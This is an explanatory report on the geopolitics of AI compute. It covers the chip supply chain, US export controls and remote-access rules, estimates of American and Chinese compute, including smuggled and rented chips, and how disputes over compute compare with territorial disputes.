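# Compute, chips and data centres in disputes between unequal states

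## Chips, data centres, model access and the states that dispute them

Compute is the processing capacity needed to train and run AI systems. It comes from AI chips, which are processors designed for the arithmetic of AI models and work together by the thousand in data centres. Only a few firms in a few countries can make the most advanced chips, and American companies own most of the servers that run the strongest models. States without their own chips and servers depend on others that can withhold access. In October 2022 the United States began to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Since then, governments have disputed who may buy the chips, rent them in someone else's data centre or use the models.

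### The supply chain

Nvidia, a Californian company, dominates the design of AI chips, and analysts still count compute in units of its H100, a chip from 2022. Nvidia has no chip factory, so it sends its designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which prints the circuits onto silicon wafers. TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, including those of Nvidia's American competitors. It needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest circuits, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells them.

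A fast processor is of little use if data reaches it slowly, so each AI chip sits beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea make most of this memory, and Micron of the United States makes most of the rest. The next stage, packaging, joins processor and memory on a common base. TSMC also does most of this work for the leading chips. Computer makers, many of them Taiwanese, then build the packages into servers.

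The servers go into a data centre, which supplies power, cooling and the fast links that let thousands of chips work on one task. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the leading companies renting out this capacity, alongside smaller AI chip specialists called neoclouds. Developers train a model in a data centre by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without its developer. Most users of the strongest models have no copy, so they send questions over the network to servers that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google controls and receive answers back.

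A chokepoint is a stage controlled by so few firms or states that they can cut others off. This chain has several, in different countries. The American government owns neither ASML nor TSMC, and it cannot count on its allies' help. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* mentions Senate proposals to compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers.

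China has its own firms at most stages of chip production. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, lists Cambricon for design, SMIC for fabrication, NAURA for etching and deposition tools and Jiangsu Changjing for packaging. SMIC reported a monthly capacity of about 1.12 million wafers in September 2026, up from 1.02 million a year earlier, but that figure includes all types of chips and is a poor guide to AI chip capacity. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms analyst quoted by the newspaper, says the most advanced lithography machines remain a bottleneck.

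### The legal tools

The United States regulates foreign parts of this chain through its Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. An *export licence* is the government's permission to ship or pass on a controlled item to a given buyer or country. Whether an exporter needs one depends on the item, its destination, the recipient and the use. Officials assess applications under a published review policy. They normally reject applications subject to a presumption of denial but may approve those subject to case-by-case review. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made certain chips for China and Macau eligible for case-by-case review.

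The *Entity List* names foreign companies, institutes and government bodies. American firms may still buy from a listed company, but anyone selling it specified American goods needs a licence. BIS first published the list in 1997 out of concern about weapons of mass destruction, and by July 2024 it had about 715 Chinese entries. The list has since become a bargaining tool in talks with Beijing. In September 2025 BIS extended it to subsidiaries at least half owned by a listed firm, and two months later, after those talks, it suspended the extension. The suspension now runs to 10 January 2027.

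*Jurisdiction over foreign-made goods* matters most for chips. Under the foreign direct product rule, an item made in a foreign factory falls under American regulations if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or of a plant that is itself such a product. Advanced foundries everywhere use American design software or machines, so a chip that a Taiwanese firm makes for a Chinese customer can need an American licence even if it never enters the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can apply this rule specifically to parties on its Entity List. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that BIS did so in October 2023 for two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. Any foundry that makes chips for them now needs permission to deliver them. In December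 2024, BIS issued a further rule that added controls on high-bandwidth memory and extended American jurisdiction over foreign-made products.

To decide which chips need a licence, officials use a measure called total processing performance (TPP). It dates from the revision of the chip rules in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In simplified form:

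TPP = peak trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying 1,979 by the bit length, 8, gives the chip's total processing performance (TPP), about 15,800. On 16-bit numbers it does half as many operations, each on numbers twice as long, so the product hardly changes. A maker therefore cannot lower the score by quoting the speed at another precision. Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025) says the main control covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, less than a third of the H100's. It also covers chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their "performance density", roughly TPP per square millimetre of chip, is at least 5.92. This second test covers small, dense chips that a buyer could combine.

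Total processing performance (TPP) does not measure memory. Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, has a TPP of only about 2,400, but it moves data to and from memory faster than the H100 does, which matters a lot when a trained model answers questions. In April 2025 the US government required export licences for the H20 despite its low TPP.

### The three things a state can be refused

A state can deny another state *chips* by stopping shipments at the border or at the foundry. Before November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), American rules required a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, or to any company in the world with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the regulations). A licence can carry conditions. The January 2026 rule, as published in the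 Federal Register, caps total shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to American users, and requires the Chinese recipient to screen out unauthorised remote users. Of Nvidia's processors, only the H20 and H200 are cleared for China, and Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación para evitar el desvío de chips* (2026) places both two generations behind the company's best.

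Chips are also small, valuable and easy to resell. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, conceded to the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026 that smugglers move computers containing its chips, according to *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), an article on a German investors' site. He pointed to the long supply chain, in which Nvidia sells to computer makers, who then resell. The largest allegation so far concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. La República's *Nvidia endurece los controles sobre sus chips en el extranjero* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Megaspeed sent about $12 billion of processors to China between March 2024 and June 2025. American authorities are still investigating. Nvidia now requires foreign neoclouds to run software that verifies each chip's location, but a chip that has reached a forbidden buyer keeps working, and the seller can only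 withhold future chips.

*Rented capacity* is easier to take back, because the data centre's operator can close the account. Remote access means renting compute in another country instead of importing the chips, and for years American rules mostly did not restrict it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that officials did not consider it an export, because a provider of computing capacity ships no goods, software or technology to the customer. A Chinese company that could not import an H100 could therefore use one in Malaysia over the network. In May 2025 BIS warned that supplying chips to data centres that train models for companies from China or other embargoed countries was a "red flag" for military uses, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports, but it set no general limit.

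That changed with a rule of November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre gives companies from Macau or the embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total. At 15,800 apiece that is about 760 H100s; The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) passes on a figure of 750. The American state broadcaster, in VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, counts about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, which implies some 36,000 TPP for each. (The "SI" in the title stands for "super intelligence", the term that American officials now use for AI.)

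BIS regulates indirectly, through the exporter, who must ask the foreign data centre who its customers are. If the data centre cannot or will not give enough information, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of the forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that chips already in place can require a new authorisation when the operator changes what it does with them. BIS's authority to do all this is less certain. WilmerHale observes that the agency had earlier backed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress. The House passed that bill in January 2026, but it has not become law.

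A developer can most easily refuse access to a model when it runs the model on its own servers, because it can turn down a customer or cut one off the same day. A competitor can get around this in two ways. If it has an account, it can train its own model on the answers, a technique known as distillation. It can also use a model whose developer has published the weights, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with V4-Pro. Nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded, but the competitor still needs chips to run the model, so its use is limited by the compute it has.

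American export law briefly covered models as well. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required licences to export unpublished weights if training had taken more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The Trump administration never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule deleted the control. The company that owns a model therefore largely decides whether to withhold it, unless a government pressures the company by other means.

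### Three kinds of unequal pair

An unequal pair is two states in dispute, one of which has far more of the relevant capability than the other. The weaker state's options depend on the form the inequality takes.

The United States and China are *leader and challenger*. China has less compute and weaker chips, but its industry can narrow the gap and it can retaliate by cutting off supplies. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) cites US Geological Survey estimates that China produced 99% of the world's primary gallium, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony in 2025. Chipmakers and arms manufacturers need such materials. Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024. According to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), the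 ban was widely seen as retaliation for American chip controls. Beijing has since suspended it for limited periods.

The United States and the countries that host or buy its chips, among them the United Arab Emirates, Malaysia and the European states, are *supplier and dependent*, and their disputes are mostly about terms. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts recipients with American headquarters if the supplier reports monthly. A Malaysian company in Johor therefore needs a licence for chips that an American company there can buy without one. For the Emirates, the exception covers only entities with prior American approval. European allies also depend on American decisions about access. The Diffusion Rule included Germany, France and eight other members of the European Union among 18 favoured partners,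 but left out the rest of the Union, including Poland. Compute sovereignty, the degree to which a state controls the compute it relies on, can come from location, ownership, supply or law. A foreign-owned data centre full of American chips gives its host little beyond location.

Iran is a *state shut out* of the supply altogether. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists both Iran and China as embargoed countries, but in practice China can get H200 licences considered and can respond to a refusal with one of its own. Iran makes no advanced chips and controls no chokepoint in the supply chain, so it can only apply pressure by means outside the chip trade.

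Some of these pairs are also strategic rivals, meaning that the two states have long treated each other as competitors and possible military threats. The United States and China fit this definition, as do the United States and Iran, but the United States and Malaysia do not. A rivalry can continue even when the two leaders are cordial. Three days after BIS released its rule on remote access, Donald Trump told Xi Jinping that "we are never going to have a problem". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports the remark alongside the two governments' continuing disagreement over chips.

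A state's stakes in a dispute are what it believes it would gain or lose, so two states may value the same shipment quite differently. Officials of one government may also disagree, and the phrase "American stakes" obscures such differences. Huang argued for years that strict controls hand the Chinese market to Huawei, and Trump sided with him against members of the administration. In November 2026 the Treasury Secretary publicly criticised the Commerce Department for being slow to restrict sales to Megaspeed, and Trump suggested that Commerce may have wanted to avoid harming relations with Beijing.

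The main events up to early December 2026 run as follows.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| October 2023 | BIS revises the chip rules and lists 13 Chinese chip entities | Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg |
| December 2024 | BIS adds high-bandwidth memory and more foreign-made products | Bureau of Industry and Security |
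| December 2024 | China bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | The Straits Times |
| 13 January 2025 | The Biden administration announces the AI Diffusion Rule | Mondaq |
| April 2025 | China imposes export controls on seven rare earths | VOA |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule | Mondaq |
| October 2025 | China broadens its rare-earth controls | VOA |
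| Late October 2025 | Trump and Xi reach a trade truce in Busan, South Korea | VOA |
| November 2025 | China suspends its mineral ban for a year | The Straits Times |
| Late 2025 | The Trump administration authorises H20 and H200 exports to China | Teleamazonas |
| 15 January 2026 | BIS publishes case-by-case review for certain chips to China | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| January 2026 | The House passes the Remote Access Security Act | VOA |
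| May 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing | The Straits Times |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Washington | The Straits Times |
| 12 November 2026 | Huang resigns from Nvidia over his ties to a Megaspeed executive | La República |
| 16 November 2026 | BIS releases the rule on remote access, with effect from 19 November | National Law Review |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | The Straits Times |
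| 23 November 2026 | Nvidia's board reinstates Huang | La República |
| 24 November 2026 | China prolongs the suspension of its mineral ban to 27 January 2027 | The Straits Times |
| 30 November 2026 | Nvidia announces location checks on chips at foreign neoclouds | Teleamazonas |
| 3 December 2026 | Huang testifies on chip smuggling before the Senate Banking Committee | *Chip-Exportkontrollen* |

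## Counts of who holds compute

Researchers have counted national shares of compute in four ways: by where the machines are, by who runs or owns them, by who made the chips and by who uses them. The results differ most for data centres that involve several countries. One in Malaysia, with American chips, a Singaporean operator and Chinese customers, counts towards a different state under each method.

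| Counted by | State | Why that state matters |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Malaysia | It can inspect the building, tax it or cut its power |
| Operator | Singapore | It can give orders to the company |
| Chip maker | United States | It can refuse the company more chips |
| User | China | Its firms train and run their models there |

In practice, a data centre and the chips inside it can have owners from different countries. Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company under investigation over chips sent to China, has installed Nvidia hardware in Malaysian data centres. It was also once due to rent space in Malaysia from Bridge Data Centres, which is backed by the American investment firm Bain Capital, according to *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology.

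To add up chips of different speeds, analysts usually convert them into H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak operations per second on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, so two chips that are half as fast as an H100 count as one H100.

### Where the machines stand

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, compiled a dataset of about 500 systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. A system qualified if it was on a single campus, used AI chips and, when it started up, had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system. The team searched company announcements, the Top500 list of supercomputers and the records of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. In March 2025, the United States had about 75% of the dataset's total theoretical peak performance and China had about 15%. Britain, Germany and Japan, which were strong in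 older kinds of supercomputing, had marginal shares.

The dataset covers an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Pilz and colleagues still think its national shares are broadly representative, and it includes about half of the systems behind the 25 largest known training runs. But firms and governments differ in how much they publish, and the 1% threshold excludes countries with only small clusters. Many of the systems also serve remote customers, so Chinese companies may be using part of the American 75%.

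Synergy Research Group, a market analyst, puts the American share lower, at 54% of the capacity of very large data centres, probably because its count includes ordinary cloud servers, which are spread more widely than AI chips. A third map of location, *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024) by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, shows where public cloud companies have placed graphics processors, the most common type of AI chip. Like the other two, it assigns each machine to the country that hosts it.

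### Who runs or owns them

A state can claim legal authority over its own companies wherever they work, so an American firm running a data centre in Germany may have to obey both governments. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how far such claims reach. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, a standard question about each of 193 countries and checked every recorded entry by hand. By the third quarter of 2024 they had recorded 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, all outside the United States and worth $360 billion in total.

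American companies operated only 18% of these projects, but their projects were large and made up 48% of the investment. Among projects with a reported AI use, the figures were 27% and 56%. Projects operated by Chinese companies made up 5% of the total investment, most of it inside China. The team could confirm a domestic operator for just 11%, which is awkward for governments that paid for local data centres to gain independence.

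These percentages are rough. The team used investment as a stand-in for compute because few projects publish their chip numbers, and they found no operator for 36% of the investment. American firms ran about 75% of the part with a known operator, so 48% may be too low. But Chinese projects are thinly reported, which makes the American share look larger. The search question also included the term "sovereign compute projects", so it may have missed commercial data centres that no government promotes.

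Richardson and colleagues then combined their result with Synergy's to estimate how much of the world's compute the American government could claim authority over, through either location or operator:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

Repeating the calculation with the 56% for AI projects gives 80%, but this combines an AI figure with Synergy's 54%, which covers data centres of every kind. Replacing the 54% with the 75% from Pilz and colleagues would give 0.75 + (0.25 × 0.56), or 89%. Both results measure the reach of a legal claim. Actual control depends on whether the company complies and whether the host government objects. In the Malaysian example, the United States has no claim through the operator, and its influence comes from the chips.

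Counts by owner show a wider gap between the United States and China than counts by location. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) projects that China will own less than 5% as much compute as the United States in 2026, a ratio of more than twenty to one, compared with Pilz and colleagues' five to one by location. Part of the difference comes from the later date and different data, and part may come from American-owned machines abroad, which a count by location assigns to their host countries. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* (2026) gives a ratio of roughly sixteen to one.

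### Who made the chips

The gap is widest in current production. A Hudson Institute paper reports a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which expects the United States to produce the equivalent of about 6.89 million B300s, a recent Nvidia chip, in 2026. It expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of between 62,000 and 160,000, or 1–2% of the American figure. The American figure counts chips designed by American companies, though TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan.

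The Council on Foreign Relations tested whether Huawei could close the gap with Nvidia by producing more chips. Its analysis assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, and four million in 2027. Huawei's total computing power would still fall from about 5% of Nvidia's to 2%, because Nvidia's output was growing faster.

Huawei's share is much larger when chips are counted by number. It shipped 812,000 of the four million AI chips sold in China in 2025, or 20%, and Nvidia shipped 2.2 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026). In this count, a Huawei chip counts the same as a much faster Nvidia chip. The shares are also disputed. The same article gives Nvidia 55% of the Chinese market in 2025 on this count and 40% in an estimate by the investment bank Bernstein.

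Sales of new chips can also give a misleading picture of the compute Chinese developers use. The market researcher TrendForce expects domestic chips to take nearly 90% of sales in China in 2026. Yet the Institute for Progress expects about 65% of the compute available to China in 2027 to come from American-designed chips, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian trade report. Both forecasts can be right, because the second includes older chips, smuggled ones and those that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch AI looked at 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90% of them on Western hardware.

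### Who uses them

Counting compute by user means including rented machines, but cloud companies seldom name their customers, so analysts have to infer who they are. DayOne runs the two largest data centres with probable Chinese tenants in the Malaysian state of Johor. It gets 69% of its revenue from an unnamed technology company with "a leading short-form video platform". ChinaTalk takes this company to be ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Three Johor data centres hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that six leading models from four Chinese laboratories show signs of having been trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which those laboratories can only rent or smuggle.

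In April 2026 ChinaTalk's analysts thought that remote access supplied more than a third of China's compute. By November, using a new model, they put the share at about a fifth. It rises to a third, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, for compute suitable for training the most advanced models, because rented chips tend to be in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. ChinaTalk calls these numbers illustrative.

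The Institute for Progress has made the most widely quoted forecast. It estimates that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, as Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (2026). The institute added up Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud capacity. ServerNews puts remote access at 1 million of 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million of 8.8 million in 2027, which is 22% and 32%, so both of the institute's fractions are rounded up.

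The press accounts give these as single figures with no margin of error. ChinaTalk's revision from over a third to a fifth within seven months suggests the margin should be wide. The forecast for 2027 also assumed that rentals would keep growing, and the American rule of November 2026 on remote access is meant to stop that growth.

### Smuggled chips

Export records don't include smuggled chips, so their number also has to be inferred. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggled chips would account for about a third of China's compute at the median and more than half at the top of the range. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese firms rent abroad.

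Epoch AI estimated the figure in two ways. For the export-side estimate, its researchers counted the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, about 280,000 H100-equivalents. The case against employees of the American server maker Supermicro and the allegations about Megaspeed account for nine-tenths of that total. The researchers reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated claims, then scaled it up, assuming that only about a quarter of the trade has come to light. They based that detection rate partly on experience with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and they consider anything from 10% to 80% plausible. This guess affects the export-side result more than any other.

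The Chinese-side estimate is the number of grey-market sellers multiplied by the number of chips each sells in a year, which might be 200 or 12,000. Its median was about 700,000 chips, compared with about 530,000 for the export-side estimate.

The two medians are close but not fully independent, since some of the same smugglers appear in both sets of evidence. Earlier estimates do not provide an independent check either. CNAS (2025), a study from the Center for a New American Security, put smuggling in 2024 at around 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk started from that figure to estimate a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI used the CNAS method for its count of sellers. An error in the CNAS assumptions could therefore affect all three estimates.

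News reports conflict on the Institute for Progress's estimate of China's smuggled compute. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) says that smuggling would provide 7% of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, in addition to nearly a third from rentals. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* (2026) cites the same institute as saying that smuggling provides a fifth of current supply. If both percentages refer to the totals in ServerNews, smuggled compute would fall from about 920,000 H100-equivalents to 620,000 in a year, which is hard to believe because smuggled chips keep working. The two articles may use different definitions or different editions of the estimate, and neither percentage is safe to quote without its date. Both the 920,000 and 620,000 figures fall within Epoch AI's range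 for 2025.

### Secret clusters, chip quality and idle machines

Datasets built on public announcements miss military clusters that are never announced. Richardson and colleagues note that some governments deliberately underreport their computing projects, especially supercomputers, and that this weakens the coverage of China in their own data. Estimates based on chip supply can include an unannounced cluster's chips in the national total, but they cannot show that the military is using them.

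Satellite images can help estimate the compute at large sites, but they can't identify the customers who use it. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses images and public documents to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. It estimates that the campus has up to 286 megawatts of power for AI computing but only about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. Huawei's chips do less work per watt than Nvidia's, so a count in megawatts would overstate China's compute.

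ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (2026) points out that peak speed is also an imperfect measure, because it ignores memory and software. By that measure, Nvidia's H20 counts as only about 15% of an H100, even though its memory is faster. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the restrictions of April 2025, and Epoch AI counts them as 220,000 H100-equivalents.

Chinese sources usually publish totals in exaflops (billions of billions of operations per second), which can be converted into chip counts only if the precision of the operations is known. Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports an industry forecast of 2,576.5 exaflops for 2026. A Chinese research centre put the total at 2,592 by the end of September, according to a Bulgarian newspaper article, 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности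 за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026). The forecast equals about 1.3 million H100s if it refers to 8-bit operations, or 2.6 million if it refers to 16-bit operations, at which an H100 is half as fast.

These totals describe what the machines could do if they ran constantly at full capacity. ChinaTalk tried to allow for idle time by estimating China's compute twice in April 2026. Aqib Zakaria added up the chips that China had bought, made, smuggled or rented and got about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. His colleague Nick Corvino, in *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, started from the work that Chinese AI systems do, and estimated that chatbots, video generators, surveillance and other services need the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running nonstop. He estimated that chips serving users are busy only about 55% of the time, which raises the need to 431,000. Training takes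 another 128,000, for a total of roughly 558,000. Corvino then assumed that only 20% of China's chips are in use at any moment, which also brought him to 2.8 million.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because four-fifths of Corvino's total comes from that last assumption. He considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible. At 10%, China would have about 5.6 million H100-equivalents, and at 30%, about 1.9 million.

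## How compute differs from territory as an object of dispute

Much of what political scientists know about why states fight comes from disputes over land. Most wars between states are between neighbours, and scholars long thought this too obvious to study, since an army can most easily reach the country next door. Vasquez (1995), in *Why Do Neighbors Fight?*, argued that neighbours might fight mainly because they disagree about who should hold a piece of land, and less because they are close or deal with each other often. If he is right, a dispute over AI chips should be less dangerous than a dispute over a border, even between neighbours.

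### Why states fight over land

Vasquez and Henehan (2001) tested this idea in *Territorial Disputes and the Probability of War, 1816-1992*, using militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. They sorted the disputes by whether a state wanted to change who held some territory, another government's policy, or who governed. Disputes over territory were more likely to end in war than the others, and disputes over policy ended in war less often than expected by chance. Vasquez (2001) compared pairs of states instead of single disputes. The probability that a pair would fight at least one war with each other was high if more than a quarter of their disputes were over territory, and comparatively low if the share was smaller.

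An American refusal to sell chips would be a policy dispute in this scheme. But a dispute enters the data only after a state has threatened force, and quarrels over export licences rarely lead to such threats. The data therefore cannot be used to estimate how likely a chip dispute is to become militarised.

The share of wars fought over territory depends heavily on how researchers count. A Belfer Center policy memo (2014) gives a range from one quarter to three quarters. A review by Paul Hensel and Hein Goemans, cited in War on the Rocks, found a territorial issue in 85% of deadly conflicts between states since 1945. The presence of a territorial issue is a loose test, because two states can have a border dispute and fight mainly about something else.

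*The Issue Correlates of War Territorial Claims Data, 1816-2001*, by Frederick, Hensel and Macaulay, lists 843 territorial claims. It includes claims that stayed peaceful, so researchers can use it to measure how often that happens. A claim qualified only if a government's official representatives explicitly demanded sovereignty over a specific piece of land that another state held. About 42% of the claims led to at least one militarised dispute, and 27.5% led to one with deaths. Of the 736 claims that had ended by 2001, conquest settled 9%, or 25% if treaties that confirmed the result of fighting also count as conquest. Talks between the two governments settled 34%, or 29% under the broader definition of conquest.

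Claims to more valuable land escalated much more often. Frederick and colleagues scored each claim on three tangible features (resources, a strategic location and a resident population) and three intangible ones (homeland status, ties of identity and past rule). Each feature could add one point for each side, for a maximum of twelve. Of the claims that scored eight or more, 53% became militarised and 40% turned deadly, compared with 18% and 7% of those that scored four or less. Some land is hardly worth fighting over, so a comparison between compute and territory has to specify what kind of territory.

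The reasons for claiming land have also changed. Claims that began after 1990 scored lower on tangible features than those of 1900–1945 (3.0 out of six, compared with 4.2) and higher on intangible ones (4.2, compared with 3.6). States increasingly claim land for its history and identity, which chips mostly lack. Only 13% of the post-1990 claims led to deaths, but the data cover at most the first twelve years of each.

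In *Bones of Contention*, Hensel, Mitchell and colleagues extended this approach to other issues. They argue that governments care about goals on particular issues, and that each issue matters because of the values attached to it. These values can be tangible, such as security and wealth, or intangible, such as identity, independence and status. Territory usually ranks high in both kinds of value, while rivers and fishing grounds rank high mainly in tangible value. Disputes that matter mostly to a single company, such as American complaints about European subsidies to Airbus, rank low in both.

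Governments on both sides treat a dispute over Nvidia's sales as a matter of security and independence, so it probably ranks at least as high in importance as disputes over rivers. If only Nvidia's revenue were at stake, it would rank with the dispute over Airbus.

Hensel and colleagues studied how states pursued claims to land, rivers and maritime zones in some regions of the world. They found 318 attempts to settle a claim by threatening or using force and 1,687 peaceful attempts. In any given year, the probability of a forceful attempt rose from about 1% for the least valuable claims to about 5% for the most valuable. Territorial claims were more likely than maritime ones to become militarised, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for recent clashes and failed talks over the same claim. The difference between land and river claims was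 never significant. The kind of object in dispute may therefore matter most before the first clash, and a chip dispute that had already led to violence might not be much safer than a border dispute.

They also found that both armed conflict and attempts at peaceful settlement were less likely between unevenly matched states. They measured the mismatch with a general index of national capabilities, so a gap in compute alone may not have the same effect.

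### Rivalries over land and over rank

The United States and China compete over chips without claiming land from each other. In *Strategic Rivalries in World Politics*, Colaresi, Rasler and Thompson (2008) studied 173 strategic rivalries of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries and separated *spatial* rivalries, over territory, from *positional* rivalries, over status and influence. They found that the two kinds escalate differently. According to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, territory is central to wars between two states, while wars among several states may depend on the positional rivalries and alliances that surround a territorial conflict.

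Spatial and positional rivalries also end differently. In *On the origins, persistence and termination of spatial and positional rivalries*, Sakuwa and Thompson (2019) found that spatial rivalries tend to end when the states settle their borders. Positional and mixed rivalries depended much less on whether there was a border dispute.

Compute fits the positional kind better, because governments want it largely for the military and economic standing it may bring. An agreement on chip sales would then remove one cause of friction between Washington and Beijing, but they would still compete for rank. A supplier and a dependent, such as the United States and Malaysia, do not compete for rank, so an agreement on terms could settle most of their dispute.

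### The properties compared

The table compares territory and compute, with oil as a middle case.

| Property | Territory | Oil | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Fixed | Fields are fixed, barrels move | Chips move, factories and data centres do not |
| Supply | Finite | Finite, and gone once burned | Factories make more each year |
| Value over time | Lasting | A stored barrel keeps its energy | Falls as rivals build larger clusters |
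| Division | Easy on a map, often hard in politics | By barrel or share of revenue | By chip, hour or permitted use |
| Use at a distance | Very limited | Only after shipping | Over a network |
| Measurement | Area is easy, worth is hard | Barrels are easy, reserves are estimates | Speed is easy, actual use is hard |
| Symbolic value | Often high | Sometimes high | Usually low |
| Gain from seizure | Land, people and resources | Wells that a conqueror can work | Machines that need foreign parts and soon fall behind |

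Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is easier to regulate than the other ingredients of AI because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply is concentrated. They wrote mainly for policymakers who want to oversee AI, but the same properties affect what states can demand of each other.

A large cluster is *detectable* because it needs so much power and space. By their calculation, 20,000 H100s use more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and the building can cover several football fields. A government could hide one underground or inside another industrial site, although they knew of no AI supercomputer hidden in this way. Satellite images do not show what the machines are doing, so a state can check a limit on construction more easily than a limit on use.

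Compute is *excludable* because whoever holds a chip can disconnect everyone else, and two users cannot use the same capacity at once. Algorithms are harder to withhold. In the 1970s the United States tried to restrict RSA, a method of encryption, and failed. Excludability gives an advantage to whoever possesses the chips. Possession is also an advantage in disputes over land, but the holder may need an army to keep it.

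Compute can be quantified, so negotiators can write a number into an agreement, as American officials did with their limit of 12 million TPP (total processing performance) on remote access. By contrast, India and Pakistan could agree on the exact area of Kashmir and still have no common measure of its worth.

*Concentrated supply* of compute creates chokepoints, and Sastry and colleagues note that production is hard to increase quickly. But a chokepoint loses its force if other producers catch up, which can't happen with a territory such as Kashmir because nobody can produce another one.

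The contrast with territory in symbolic value is less clear for models than for chips. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-4 gave South Koreans a reason to build their own language models when it stated that South Korea and Japan dispute the ownership of Dokdo, a group of islets that South Korea considers its own. Few people care where a processor comes from the way they care about Dokdo, but a model that answers questions about the nation's history can touch the same feelings.

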